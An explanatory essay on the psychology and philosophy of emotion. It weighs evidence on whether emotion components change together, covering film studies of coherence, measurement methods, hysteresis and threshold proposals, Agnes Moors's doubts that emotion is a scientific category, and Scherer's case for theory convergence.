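Researchers often don't need to decide how much coordination makes a reaction an emotion. A psychologist can ask whether people with more coordinated reactions recover more slowly from a shock without saying which of them had an emotion. According to Moors, some appraisal theorists go further and try to explain particular components, such as the tendency to attack, freeze or avoid something, without worrying about whether these are emotional.

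But some questions require a yes-or-no decision about whether something is an emotion. We can't count how many emotions someone has in a day, or say how long each lasts, without deciding when one begins and ends. We also can't check whether every emotion involves an appraisal without deciding which states are emotions.

If we speak of degrees of coordination, we still have to choose which components to include, and that choice can be arbitrary. Suppose a second film viewer's six correlations are all 0.5. With all four components, the second viewer scores 0.50 and the first scores 0.45, so the second is more coordinated. Without facial expression, the second still scores 0.50 but the first scores 0.70, so the first is more coordinated.

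### Looking for a natural jump

The threshold would be much less arbitrary if coordination changed suddenly at some point. Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins proposed something similar for the importance of an event. Someone of modest means wouldn't care about losing a one-dollar bet but would be anxious about losing 500 dollars. As the stake rises, the prospect of losing must begin to matter at some point. They compared this to water turning to ice, where a change in quantity produces a change in kind. In their model, the threshold is specific to a person, a time and a type of emotion.

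The comparison shows what a natural boundary would be like, but it isn't evidence that one exists. A person's concern might increase smoothly with every extra dollar.

Scherer applied the idea to coordination in *Emotions as Episodes of Subsystem Synchronization Driven by Nonlinear Appraisal Processes* (2000), and Sander and colleagues developed it. They treat the body's systems as oscillators, which vary rhythmically, as breathing and heartbeat do. Oscillators that influence one another can fall into a common rhythm without an external pacemaker. An appraisal might push the components from loosely connected activity into a synchronized state, an attractor like the marble's resting place in a bowl.

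Their illustration comes from research on smell in rabbits. When a rabbit inhales, activity in its smell receptors sets off a rhythmic burst in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells. The burst spreads to connected areas, and the researchers who studied it interpret it as a sudden shift from disorderly activity to an attractor. Sander and colleagues suggest that appraisal might trigger a similar shift in human emotion. Human emotion is very different from a rabbit's sense of smell, and they offer the idea as a possible model rather than a finding.

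They also expect some emotional changes to show hysteresis, meaning that the effect of a cause depends on what came before. Suppose we measure a man's frustration from 0 to 10. His anger stays low until his frustration reaches 7, then flares up and doesn't subside until his frustration drops to 3. At 5 he may be calm or furious, depending on whether his frustration is rising or falling. If coordination behaved like this, no single level of frustration would separate emotion from no emotion, but there could still be a clear gap between the two states.

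The end of an emotion may be less clear than its beginning. Sander and colleagues think synchronization usually weakens steadily as an episode ends, although a new appraisal can abruptly push the person into a different state. So even if their theory is right, we might be able to say exactly when the cyclist became afraid but not when she stopped being afraid.

### What would count as evidence of a jump?

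If most episodes had coordination scores either below 0.2 or above 0.6, with few in between, this would suggest two distinct states. But researchers could produce the same gap by accident if they showed people only very dull and very frightening films. A better experiment would increase the threat in small, even steps. If coordination barely changed for several steps and then jumped, that would support the idea of two states, while an even rise would not.

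The researchers could then reduce the threat in the same steps. If coordination fell sharply at a lower level of threat than the one at which it had risen sharply, this would be evidence of hysteresis. They would have to wait long enough at each step to guard against simpler explanations, such as a heart that takes time to slow down. They could also interrupt people with a small distraction, since a stable state should recover from it.

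The jump would have to appear across several reasonable ways of measuring coordination. A long time window can make a sudden change look gradual, and a rating scale with only "calm" and "afraid" can make a gradual change look sudden.

Some methods for finding synchronized moments already exist. In *Computational imaging during video game playing shows dynamic synchronization*, researchers scanned the brains of people playing video games. They identified a brain network for each of four emotion components, traced each network's activity over time, and looked for moments when the networks were synchronized. Finding such moments doesn't establish that synchronization jumps, because synchronization that rises and falls smoothly also has peaks. But recordings like these could show how quickly people enter and leave the synchronized state.

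Even a clear jump in coordination might not mark the beginning of an emotion, since sprinting might also cause such a jump. Researchers would have to show that the jump occurs when people appraise something as important and that it corresponds reasonably well to what we ordinarily call emotions. Moors would still be right that using the jump as the boundary is a choice, but researchers would have a good reason for making it.

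### Letting the cut-off vary

A single cut-off for everyone may be unrealistic. For example, Walsh says that people with high blood pressure may have different heart readings from other people when they are angry. She suggests that researchers may need a range of values for each context, and that patterns reliable within one person may weaken when researchers generalize across people. Moors also thinks people probably differ in how readily an appraisal gives them an urge to act.

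One way to allow for this is to compare each person's coordination with their own normal level. Suppose the mean correlation among components is normally 0.10 for Ana and 0.35 for Ben, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 for each. Both now score 0.45, which is 3.5 standard deviations above normal for Ana but only one for Ben. If an emotion requires a rise of at least two standard deviations, Ana is having an emotion and Ben isn't.

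Someone still has to choose the threshold of two standard deviations and decide what counts as normal. If Ben is anxious nearly all the time, his usual score already includes his anxiety, so the rule may imply that he rarely has an emotion. A baseline from a period when he was calm would avoid this, but we would need a way to tell that he was calm without using the rule.

Researchers might also adjust the cut-off until it gives the answer they expect. If a woman says she was furious but scores only 0.3, they could decide that her cut-off must be 0.25. The theory would then predict nothing, because it could be made to fit any case. To avoid this, researchers would have to set each person's cut-off before looking at the episodes they want to classify.

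However, a cut-off can vary without being arbitrary. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 90°C at 3,000 metres, but boiling is a real change of state at both altitudes. If the components of emotion synchronized abruptly, but at different points in different people, researchers could look for each person's threshold and try to explain the differences.

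## Do the components of human emotions change together?

Scherer expects the components of an emotion to become more closely synchronized when the emotion begins. Psychologists have tested this mainly by showing people films while recording their feelings, expressions and bodily responses. On average, people's expressions match their feelings fairly closely, but their heart and sweat gland activity is only loosely related to what they feel. Even this much coordination may not be specific to emotion, because the few researchers who also showed neutral films found a similar link between feeling and the body during those films.

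### Watching an amusing and a sad film

In *The tie that binds*, Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005) showed 59 female students a film with a sad scene between two amusing ones. The students turned a dial to report, second by second, how amused or sad they felt. Trained coders used a dial to rate how amused or sad each student looked. Sensors recorded skin conductance and several cardiovascular measures, which the researchers combined into a single cardiovascular score.

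The researchers then correlated the measures over the course of the film, separately for each student. These are the averages:

| Pair of measures | Amusement | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling and facial behaviour | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Feeling and skin conductance | 0.51 | −0.39 |
| Feeling and cardiovascular activity | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The −0.39 means that students' skin conductance tended to fall as they became sadder. This still counts as coordination, since components can change together in opposite directions. Some students' heart activity may also have changed with their sadness despite the 0.00, because students varied widely and positive and negative correlations may have cancelled out.

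The associations between amusement and bodily responses remained when the researchers accounted for bodily movement, so the physical effort of laughing probably doesn't fully explain them. They also checked whether using the dial had changed the students' reactions, and found little or no difference from people who watched without one.

Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024), in *Coherence of emotional response systems*, reviewed this study and eight others with similar methods. On average, feeling and behaviour correlated at 0.49 in five American studies (range 0.13 to 0.74), and feeling and physiology at 0.28 in six (range 0.09 to 0.43). Two of those six used the same 63 people, so the six provide less evidence than six independent samples would.

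A straight-line relation with feeling accounts for about 24 per cent of the variation in behaviour and 8 per cent of the variation in physiology. These shares are the squares of the correlations.

Individuals also differ widely from the averages. When Zerwas and colleagues tested 160 women in 2023 with a similar film, individual correlations between feeling and behaviour ran from −0.72 to 0.92. A woman with a strongly negative correlation tended to look more cheerful the worse she felt, perhaps because she was hiding her feelings.

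### Comparing people and following one person

Other researchers have compared people with one another, asking, for example, whether those who felt most amused by a film also smiled most. According to the 2024 review, the correlations in these comparisons range from small and negative to large and positive.

Suppose three people watch a comedy with three scenes, and we score their amusement and their smiling from 0 to 10:

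| Viewer | Amusement by scene | Smiling by scene | Average amusement | Average smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Emil | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Farah | 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 8 |

All three viewers smile more as they become more amused, so the correlation between amusement and smiling within each person is 1. But if we compare their averages, the most amused viewer smiles least, and the correlation across people is −1. This may be because Dora is reserved and Farah smiles at everything.

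Feeling and skin conductance can also correlate across people without changing together from moment to moment in any one person. This happens if people who sweat a lot happen to give high ratings of their feelings.

Scherer's claim is about how one person's components change during an episode, so only the correlation within a person is relevant to coordination. In the cyclist's case, the claim is about what happened to her when the door opened, not whether her heart beats faster than other cyclists' hearts. A high correlation within a person doesn't show whether the components affect one another or merely share a cause.

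### From recordings to a score

Researchers usually reduce each recording to one value per second. They then shift one recording against the other by up to ten seconds in either direction, because some responses are slower than others. This gives 21 correlations for each pair of measures, and they keep the largest.

Some researchers keep its sign and others ignore it, and this can make an enormous difference. Saito and colleagues, whose 2023 study is in the 2024 review, showed five films to 56 Japanese adults and scored the same recordings both ways. These are the average correlations between how aroused people felt and their skin conductance:

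| Film | Sign kept | Sign ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| Sadness | −0.08 | 0.58 |
| Neutral | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Contentment | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Amusement | 0.00 | 0.44 |

One explanation is that feeling and skin conductance were closely linked in most people, but in opposite directions in different people. Another is that the second method produces high scores by itself, since picking the largest of 21 correlations and dropping the minus sign can never give a score below zero. Three of the six American studies of feeling and physiology ignored the sign, and they reported the three highest averages.

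Researchers can check how much of a coordination score comes from the method by pairing one viewer's feelings with a different viewer's skin conductance during the same film. If these mismatched pairs score as high as the real ones, the study gives no evidence of coordination within a person. Coordination could still exist, because a scene that frightens everyone at the same second would line up different viewers' components too.

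We can see when coherence rises or falls during a film by using a sliding window instead of a single score for the whole film. With a three-minute recording and a 30-second window, we would correlate two measures over seconds 1 to 30, then over seconds 2 to 31, and so on, which gives 151 correlations. If we analyzed a recording of the cyclist this way, we could see whether coherence rose when the door opened.

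For more than two measures, researchers can run a principal component analysis in each window. This finds the single pattern of change that accounts for as much of the variation in all the measures as possible. If there are *n* measures and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the pattern accounts for this share:

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With four unrelated measures, the share is 25 per cent. It rises to 62.5 per cent if every pair correlates at 0.5, and to 100 per cent if all four are perfectly correlated.

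All these methods measure straight-line relations, but coordinated components can be related in other ways. Suppose a man's heart slows slightly as a threat catches his attention and speeds up once the threat becomes serious. At five evenly spaced levels of threat, from lowest to highest, his heart beats 74, 71, 70, 71 and 74 times a minute. The correlation between threat and heart rate is zero, even though his heart rate can be predicted from the level of threat.

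Recurrence analysis can detect relations like this. It treats all the measures at one moment as a single state and looks for times when the person returns to nearly the same state.

### Feelings that don't reach the face

The high correlations for amusement may not be typical. Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013), in *Coherence between emotion and facial expression*, reviewed laboratory experiments on adults and found that smiling had high coherence with amusement but only low to moderate coherence with other positive emotions. Surprise and disgust produced even part of their traditional expressions in only a minority of cases. The little evidence on anger and fear pointed to low coherence. One study suggested that coherence can be high for sadness in particular situations.

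How coherent surprise appears depends on how we measure coherence. In eight experiments that Reisenzein and colleagues published in 2006, most people were surprised, but only 4 to 25 per cent showed any surprised expression. Yet in an earlier experiment with a 45-question quiz, Reisenzein found a within-person correlation of 0.46 between how surprising people found the answers and how surprised they looked. These results are compatible because if someone raises their eyebrows only at the few most surprising answers, their expression and feeling will correlate even though their face stays still most of the times they are surprised.

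The percentages are the more serious problem for a theorist who thinks that fear or surprise *includes* an expression, while the correlation matters more for one who requires only that the components change together.

### From appraisal to facial muscles

Studies that use films to evoke emotions usually leave out appraisal, which drives the other components in Scherer's theory. Gentsch, Grandjean and Scherer (2014), in *Coherence explored between emotion components*, tried to include it. They recorded people's brain activity and facial muscles during a gambling game. The researchers aligned the recordings to the moment people learned the result of a bet, so they could follow what happened in the fractions of a second afterwards.

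Two brain potentials served as indicators of appraisal. The first, the feedback-related negativity, appears about a quarter of a second after a result and differs between good and bad outcomes. The second, the P300, comes slightly later and tends to be larger for important or unexpected events. Processes related to the first potential mainly affected muscles in the upper face, while those related to the second mainly affected cheek muscles.

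We would expect this if successive appraisals change the face step by step, and a correlation over a whole film would not show it. But brain potentials are an indirect measure of appraisal, and the experiment connects only two components. It doesn't show that the heart, the urge to act and the feeling changed too.

### Is coherence higher during emotions?

Coherence can mark emotions off from other states only if it is higher during emotions. Two of the nine studies in the 2024 review compared emotional films with neutral ones, and both measured feeling, facial muscles and bodily responses. One was the Japanese study. In the other, also from 2023, Constantinou and colleagues showed 79 students in Cyprus two pleasant, two unpleasant and two neutral films. The table gives the average correlations with how pleasant the students felt:

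| Measure | Neutral | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frowning muscle | −0.10 | −0.47 | −0.24 |
| Smiling muscle | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Heart rate (sign ignored) | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Skin conductance | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.07 |

The students' facial muscle activity followed their feelings more closely during the emotional films, as the coordination view predicts. But the correlation between heart activity and feeling was about 0.30 whatever they were watching, and some of that figure may come from the method, because the researchers ignored whether correlations were positive or negative.

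Mauss and colleagues point out that the neutral films may not have been neutral. The Japanese participants rated a film of abstract shapes about as unpleasant as a film of a boy whose father has just died. They may have been bored, and if boredom is an emotion, the study compared one emotion with another.

The objection is reasonable, but it helps the coordination view less than it seems to. Scherer expects very high synchronization in emotions like fear and anger. If watching abstract shapes produces as much coherence as watching a bereaved child, either these scores don't measure synchronization as he means it, or synchronization is only weakly related to how strong an emotion is.

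Comparing emotions with hunger, tiredness or hard mental work would be more informative, because these states also involve feelings and bodily changes. The 2024 review recommends such comparisons but reports no results from them.

### Are the films too mild?

The low correlations could mean that emotions aren't coordinated patterns. Or emotions could be coordinated, and researchers may have missed the coordination by studying weak emotions, measuring too few components and using unsuitable statistics.

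Films provoke mild emotions compared with a car door opening in front of a cyclist. Scherer's definition requires an event relevant to a person's major concerns, and few film scenes meet that requirement. If coordination needs a strong emotion, coherence should rise with intensity. But if strong emotions disorganize us, as P. T. Young held, we might expect coherence to fall.

Five studies in the 2024 review tested whether emotional intensity affects coherence. In one, feeling and physiology were more coherent during an intense film than during three milder ones. In another, the 2005 study, students who felt more amused had more coherent behaviour and physiology, but students who felt sadder did not. The other three studies found no effect. These results weakly support Scherer and do not support Young.

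Other results don't fit that explanation well. Zerwas and colleagues also had their participants give a stressful speech, and told them that a friend and a panel of judges would watch the recording. The correlation between feeling and behaviour was 0.17 during the speech, compared with 0.49 during the film, and the correlation between feeling and skin conductance was almost zero, compared with 0.41. Reisenzein and colleagues likewise concluded that weak emotions and deliberate inhibition don't seem to explain why feelings so often don't show on the face.

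Perhaps the speakers were managing their expressions for the judges. *An Appraisal-Driven Componential Approach to the Emotional Brain* (Sander, Grandjean and Scherer, 2018) distinguishes reflex-like, habitual and voluntary levels of expression, which usually interact. A nervous speaker may smile on purpose while part of her reaction pulls her face toward a different expression. That would explain the low score for behaviour but not the one for skin conductance, which is much harder to control. Speaking and moving also affect the body, so the task may have hidden some of the coordination.

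Studies outside the laboratory can include events that people care about. Van Doren and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing emotion coherence in daily life*, followed 25 adults for four weeks with portable sensors and found that people's heart rate and skin conductance were higher when they felt more aroused. However, the study measured arousal by asking people how "awake/active" they felt, and someone who has just walked up a hill will feel active and have a fast heartbeat even without any emotion.

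### Too few components and the wrong statistics?

The five components form ten pairs, but most of the evidence concerns only two of them, feeling with behaviour and feeling with physiology. Mauss and colleagues left out behaviour with physiology because they found too few suitable studies, and none of their nine studies measured appraisal or action tendencies. The coordination view could therefore look weak even if it is right about most of the pairs, but nobody can assume that the unmeasured components are better coordinated than the measured ones.

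How closely feelings track bodily changes also depends on which aspect of a feeling people rate. When Rattel and colleagues showed 44 Austrian students 15 short films, brief changes in skin conductance correlated at 0.57 with how aroused the students felt but at only 0.22 with how pleasant they felt. Activity in the frowning muscle correlated more strongly with pleasantness (0.39) than with arousal (0.20). Researchers who ask only about pleasantness will probably underestimate how closely feelings track bodily changes.

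Measurement error lowers correlations too. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, for example, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.32. But choosing the best of 21 correlations raises scores, so we can't assume that the published figures are too low overall.

Ben Meuleman, a psychologist who models emotions as dynamic systems, objected in 2015 that researchers mostly measured two components at a time and summarised their relation in one static figure. The studies in the 2024 review partly answer this objection by allowing for delays, but they still compute only one linear correlation per film. Sander, Grandjean and Scherer write of "synchronization/pattern organization" across the five components. If they mean any organized pattern, including one in which the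 heart slows and then speeds up, a low linear correlation is weak evidence against their claim. But then they need to say in advance which patterns they expect, because almost any recording will contain some pattern.

All this explains why coordination could be stronger than the figures suggest, but only new measurements could provide evidence that it is.

### Could we be choosing the coherent cases?

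James Russell explains differently why emotions seem coordinated. He thinks the components can occur alone or in all sorts of combinations, and only occasionally happen to fit our idea of fear or anger. In his view, we remember those episodes and use them as examples, so we get the impression that the components of emotions generally change together.

The psychologist James Coan adds that the situation can coordinate a person's responses without any central fear mechanism. Someone charged by a bear has to run, running requires a fast heartbeat, and such a dangerous event is worth remembering. At the zoo, the same person may feel what they would call fear of the bear without much change in heart rate or any attempt to get away.

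This fits the moderate and variable correlations well. The correlations don't fit a strong version of Russell's view, on which the components would be unrelated unless an observer had selected the cases. In the film studies, feeling and behaviour correlated even though the researchers didn't keep only the viewers whose responses matched. Mauss and colleagues conclude that the results rule out both a central mechanism that controls every response equally and complete independence. The results don't distinguish between the more moderate views, because weak coordination within a person and a situation that prompts several responses together can produce the same correlation.

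### What would count against the coordination view?

A better test would use events that matter to people, measure all five components, and compare the same people during emotions, hard exercise and rest. Several results would then count heavily against the view:

- Coherence is no higher during clear cases of fear, anger or joy than during rest.
- It is higher during emotions than during rest, but only because people move more, and it disappears when researchers allow for movement.
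- As people become more afraid, their components become less coordinated, and no delay or nonlinear pattern explains this.
- Many people are plainly terrified or furious by every ordinary standard, but most of their components go separate ways.

If studies found that the components changed together just as closely during exercise as during fear, that would be less damaging to Scherer's view, because he could still use appraisal to distinguish the two, as he can with the sprint.

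Researchers would have to identify the clear cases of emotion without using coherence as a criterion. Otherwise Scherer, whose definition requires synchronization, could reply that any incoherent episode wasn't an emotion. That would follow from his definition. But if the definition made us deny that a man was grieving because his heart rate and facial expression didn't change with his feelings, we would have a good reason to choose another one.

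### What weak coherence means for the other answers

If an emotion is a single component, the other components needn't change closely with it. Reisenzein can accept every figure in these studies, because the effects of a feeling on the body and face also depend on other things. The figures are harder for James to explain, because if fear is the feeling of bodily changes, the feeling and the body should be closely related, and the average correlation was only 0.28. He could reply that heart rate and skin conductance are a small part of what we feel in our bodies, and that the studies didn't measure other sensations, such as a knot in the stomach. The figures are even weaker evidence about Frijda's theory, since these studies didn't measure readiness to act.

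Mauss and colleagues infer that no component can serve as the gold standard for whether an emotion has occurred. They are right that we can't measure one component and assume that the others changed too. But an emotion could still be a single component, just as a fever is a raised body temperature even though some people with a fever shiver and others sweat.

Loose coherence weakens the whole-episode answer more, because requiring all five components looks even less realistic if they often occur without one another. It is enough for a cluster definition, which only requires its features to occur together more often than chance.

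In their 2024 review, Mauss and colleagues favour a similar view. They suggest thinking of an emotion as a state with loosely connected components and fuzzy boundaries, so that we can't always say whether one has occurred. They advise researchers to specify which component they mean. A psychologist would then report that a student felt sad, that her face showed it and that her heart rate didn't change, without having to decide whether this counted as sadness.

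## What does Agnes Moors conclude from the disagreement?

Agnes Moors, a psychologist at KU Leuven in Belgium, doubts that "emotion" will ever be a useful scientific category. She thinks psychologists can explain appraisals, urges, bodily changes and feelings without first asking whether they belong to an emotion.

She came to this view gradually. In a 2009 review, she compared theorists' accounts of what causes an emotion. In the 2017 article, she tried to combine two theories whose supporters already doubted the usual view of emotion. *Demystifying Emotions* (2022) compares the main theories in psychology and philosophy and adds one of her own. In the preface, Moors explains that appraisal theories had inspired much of her earlier work, but that her laboratory failed to confirm their predictions about how appraisals affect urges to act. Other sceptics' arguments and research on motivation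 and learning also changed her mind.

Moors asks how many components a theorist includes in the emotion, which ones, and whether each is necessary, rather than presenting one component, the whole episode and coordination as three rival answers. She treats synchronization separately, as a criterion that some appraisal theorists use to tell emotions from other episodes and that can be met to different degrees.

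### From a working definition to a scientific one

Moors describes theory building as a cycle with four stages. Researchers start with a working definition of what they want to explain, propose an explanation, test it, and, if it succeeds, build it into a scientific definition.

Her toy example is water. The working definition is a clear, odourless liquid that runs in rivers and falls from the sky. The explanation is that water consists of H₂O, and chemists can test this by analysing samples of what everyone calls water. Once the explanation has passed these tests, they can define water as H₂O. The new definition helps answer further questions, such as why sugar dissolves in water and oil doesn't.

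Air once looked just as promising. Aristotle thought that air, water, earth and fire were the basic materials of the world. Air also has an easy working definition, as a transparent, odourless gas that fills the sky and our lungs. But it turned out to be a mixture of nitrogen, oxygen and other gases, with no single underlying nature. Chemists gave it up as a category and instead studied the gases, which also occur in things that aren't air, such as nitrogen in soil and protein.

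The working definition of emotion lists examples, such as fear, anger, sadness and joy, and the features they seem to have. They follow important events, involve both mind and body, are intense, arise automatically, take priority over other goals and often look irrational. A theorist may later deny, for example, that emotions are irrational, but should still be able to explain why they seem so.

According to Moors, most theorists propose a scientific definition before they have finished testing. Researchers also mainly test explanations of what causes emotions, rather than of what they consist of. That is understandable, since it is hard to think of an experiment that would show the cyclist's racing heart was part of her fear and not one of its effects.

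Theorists also start the cycle with different expectations. Most are what she calls vindicators, who expect at least a large part of the everyday category to survive. Sceptics expect that emotion, like air, will not survive as a scientific category.

### Four ways to fill a gap

Moors describes four strategies for answering objections to a definition of an emotion. For example, if a philosopher identifies fear with the judgment that something is dangerous, critics may reply that babies and dogs seem to be afraid although they can hardly form such judgments, that a person can make such a judgment calmly, and that people fear house spiders they know to be harmless. Moors takes three of the strategies from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on emotion and adds a fourth, which is to treat whatever the definition leaves out as a cause or consequence of the emotion.

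The philosopher can define the component more broadly. If "judgment" covers any processing of information, however fast and automatic, then a dog can judge that something is dangerous. But the word may then cover so much that we learn little about fear by calling it a judgment. Moors defends appraisal theorists against this charge because they define appraisal by the kind of information it processes, such as whether an event helps or hinders a goal. They can therefore count both fast and slow processes as appraisals without counting every mental process as one.

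Adding components would make fear a judgment plus an urge and a feeling. This explains why fear isn't calm, but the philosopher then has to explain what holds the parts together. Adding components also doesn't solve the problem of the dog unless the judgment becomes optional.

Some philosophers replace the judgment with a kind of perception, which works better for the spider case. A spider can look dangerous to someone who knows it isn't, just as a straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. Babies and dogs can perceive things too. But critics point out that we have no sense organ for danger, and that we have to see the spider before we can see it as dangerous.

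Finally, the philosopher can insist that fear is only the judgment, and treat the pounding heart and the urge to run as its consequences. Reisenzein takes the same approach with a different component. He identifies the emotion with a feeling and counts beliefs and desires among its causes. This keeps the definition short, but the philosopher has to accept that some things typical of an emotion are not part of it.

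A theorist who adds components to fear, or moves them outside it, changes what counts as fear but need not change the account of what happens when someone sees a spider. Replacing judgment with perception does change that account, because it implies that a person can be afraid without judging, at any level, that the spider is dangerous. Researchers could look for evidence of that.

### Similarity and fruitfulness

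Even with a well-tested explanation, theorists still have to decide how much of the everyday category to keep. Moors assesses scientific definitions by two standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The first is similarity, which means that the definition should cover mostly the same things as the everyday word. The second is fruitfulness, which means that what researchers discover about one member of the category should generally hold for the others. She treats simplicity as part of fruitfulness, because a long list of alternative conditions makes it harder to generalize.

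Diamond does well on both standards, since all diamonds consist of the same mineral. Jade doesn't, because people use the name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and a discovery about one may not hold for the other. Scientists can generalize better if they reserve the name for jadeite, but that excludes the nephrite that many people call jade.

Everyday emotions are a mixed group too. They range from terror and rage to regret and dreamy admiration, so a definition that covers them all is unlikely to support many generalizations. Theorists have responded in several ways, and most of them resemble what people have done with other categories:

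| Response | What it means for emotion | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole category and accept a cluster definition | No single feature is necessary | Lemons |
| Trim it | Some theorists leave out surprise and interest, which aren't clearly pleasant or unpleasant | Fish, once biologists had taken out whales and dolphins |
| Split it | Emotions with their own brain mechanism form one category and the rest form another | Jade, divided into two minerals |
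| Abandon it | Researchers study the components instead | Air |

Trimming can happen even when theorists start by asking people what they think. Florian Cova and Julien Deonna used a survey to collect examples of being moved, the emotion they wanted to define. Many involved births, weddings, acts of generosity or victories against the odds. They concluded that an important positive value, such as friendship or courage, stands out in such cases. They then excluded examples that didn't fit, such as being moved by the sight of a homeless person or a starving child, although some participants had listed these. This made their definition more unified, but some people would no longer recognise their own use of the word in it.

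Theorists have no rule for deciding how much similarity to give up for a given gain in fruitfulness. Two theorists could agree about all the evidence on being moved and still disagree about whether to exclude the case of the starving child.

Moors's doubts about emotion as a whole are mostly about whether the category is fruitful. If fear involves an appraisal of danger and sadness an appraisal of loss, she sees no reason to expect that discoveries about fear will apply to sadness any more than to trust, which she doesn't count as an emotion. Relevance to an important goal is a better candidate for what emotions have in common. But she suspects it is too superficial, like the difference between thinking of an apple and thinking of a cherry. The same psychological laws presumably govern both thoughts. Likewise, a very important event may produce a stronger reaction than a trivial one, but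 not a different kind.

She presents this as plausible rather than proven. If researchers found that coordination among the components jumped suddenly once an event became important enough, that would be evidence against it.

### From emotions to episodes, and from episodes to components

Many psychologists think any boundary between the emotion itself and the rest of the episode is arbitrary. Russell avoids drawing one by proposing to replace "emotion" with "emotional episode".

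Researchers still have to decide which episodes are emotional, though. The cyclist's near miss is an obvious case, unlike the slipping soap. Emotional episodes are also as varied as emotions, so the new term doesn't make the category more fruitful. Russell accepts this. He thinks that emotion is only an everyday concept, and that cognitive psychologists should explain the cognition in an episode, physiologists the bodily changes, and so on.

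In the 2017 article, Moors compares Russell's theory with dimensional appraisal theories such as Scherer's. Both replace emotions with emotional episodes, but they disagree about how strongly the components affect one another and whether emotional episodes form a scientific category. Moors agrees with the appraisal theorists that the components strongly affect one another, and with Russell that emotional episodes don't form a scientific category.

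In the 2022 book, Moors proposes that a kind of process she calls goal-directed usually determines behaviour, emotional or not. A person detects a gap between a goal and what is happening or about to happen, compares the available actions by how likely each is to close the gap and what drawbacks it has, and has an urge to take the best one. The outcome then starts the process again. On this account, the cyclist wants to stay uninjured, the door threatens that goal, and she has an urge to swerve because swerving is the best way to avoid the door. Moors thinks this can happen quickly and without conscious thought. She accepts that an event can also trigger an action through a reflex or a habit, without the person weighing the results, but she expects this to determine behaviour only in exceptional cases.

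Losing a friend and losing the soap start a cycle with the same steps. The goal of keeping a friend matters much more, so the urge and the bodily changes are stronger and the person is more likely to notice them. Moors suggests that this may be why people singled out and named such episodes. She thinks a person fighting hard and a person working hard on a book may have more in common than we would expect.

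Her approach also changes how researchers explain particular findings. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse unfair offers, and the usual explanation is that the offers make them angry. Moors's explanation leaves out anger. She suggests that they care more about being treated fairly than about the money, and that refusing is their best way to restore fairness. But without evidence of this goal apart from the refusal itself, researchers would only be renaming anger.

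### Fighting and fleeing from thieves

In an experiment published in 2019, Moors tested her theory against appraisal theories. Appraisal theorists have proposed that a person who meets an obstacle wants to fight if the obstacle is easy to control and flee if it is hard to control. Moors instead expects people to want whichever action is most likely to work.

Participants played a computer game in which they were street musicians and thieves tried to take money from their hats. They learned to move one index finger to fight and the other to flee, and then learned what worked against each of three thieves. The two theories make these predictions about their first urge:

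| What works against the thief | Appraisal prediction | Goal-directed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | Fight | Fight |
| Fleeing | Fight, because he is easy to control | Flee |
| Nothing | Flee, because he is hard to control | Neither |

Participants' eventual actions couldn't show what they had first wanted to do, because someone might want to fight, think better of it, and flee. So the researchers tried to detect the urge before anyone acted. Participants only watched a thief, and 400 milliseconds after he appeared, a magnetic pulse stimulated the part of their brain that controls movement. The pulse made the muscles of both fingers respond, and a stronger response in the "fight" finger indicated an urge to fight.

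The results supported the goal-directed theory, but only when the "fight" finger was on the participant's dominant hand. That is a serious limitation, since the theory gives no obvious reason why the hand should matter. The theft of imaginary money is also a minor event, so appraisal theorists could object, as they do about mild films, that it doesn't cause real fear or anger.

Even a clearer result would show only how urges arise. If emotional and other urges arose in the same way, researchers couldn't tell emotions from other states by how the urges arose, but emotions might still have something else in common. Reisenzein, for example, could accept Moors's account of the urge to fight and still identify anger with a feeling.

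### Is emotion really like air?

Moors qualifies the comparison by saying that air isn't an adequate category "at least not in chemistry". Engineers calculate how air flows over a wing, and physicists measure how fast sound travels through it, without treating each gas separately, because the mixture is stable enough for their purposes.

She also accepts that scientists can usefully study categories with no natural boundary. Whether a plant is a weed depends partly on what people want to grow, but researchers who study domestication can still study weeds. Similarly, the category of emotion might not help explain how an urge arises but still be useful to a doctor or a historian. Moors suspects it isn't much help even in therapy. She thinks therapists could help clients more by finding out which goals dominate the clients' lives and looking for ways to reach those goals with fewer drawbacks.

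Another weakness of the comparison is that emotional episodes are more organized than air. She thinks the components of an episode strongly affect one another, while the gases in air mostly don't react with one another under ordinary conditions. Her best reply is that components also affect one another when somebody calmly gets up to close a window, so this organization isn't special to emotion.

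### Scherer's case for convergence

Scherer (2022), in *Theory convergence in emotion science is timely and realistic*, argues that emotion theorists agree much more than their debates suggest. He quotes the psychologist Walter Mischel's joking remark that psychologists don't want to use one another's theories. He thinks that theorists also tend to attack simplified versions of one another's views. For example, critics portray basic emotion theorists as believing in six to ten emotions with rigid, inborn programs, although these theorists accept that there are many other emotions and that people and cultures differ.

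Scherer suggests finding out where theorists really disagree by asking which of them would flatly deny any element of a general model of the emotion process. His general model has much the same components as the component process model, and they also influence one another. He thinks hardly any major theorist would reject this outline.

He also proposes a working definition that theorists could develop together. It is a cluster definition with 12 features, including appraisal, action tendencies, synchronization, intensity and duration. As in his earlier ratings, he compares emotions with moods, attitudes and similar states. He calls the ratings illustrative and invites other theorists to discuss them.

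A shared list like this would make studies easier to compare, and it doesn't directly conflict with Moors's view. Scherer is proposing a working definition, which belongs to the first stage of Moors's cycle, while Moors doubts whether a scientific definition will follow at the last stage. She ends her book with a similar suggestion, a sketch that combines the mechanisms from all the major theories so that researchers can test them and remove those that fail.

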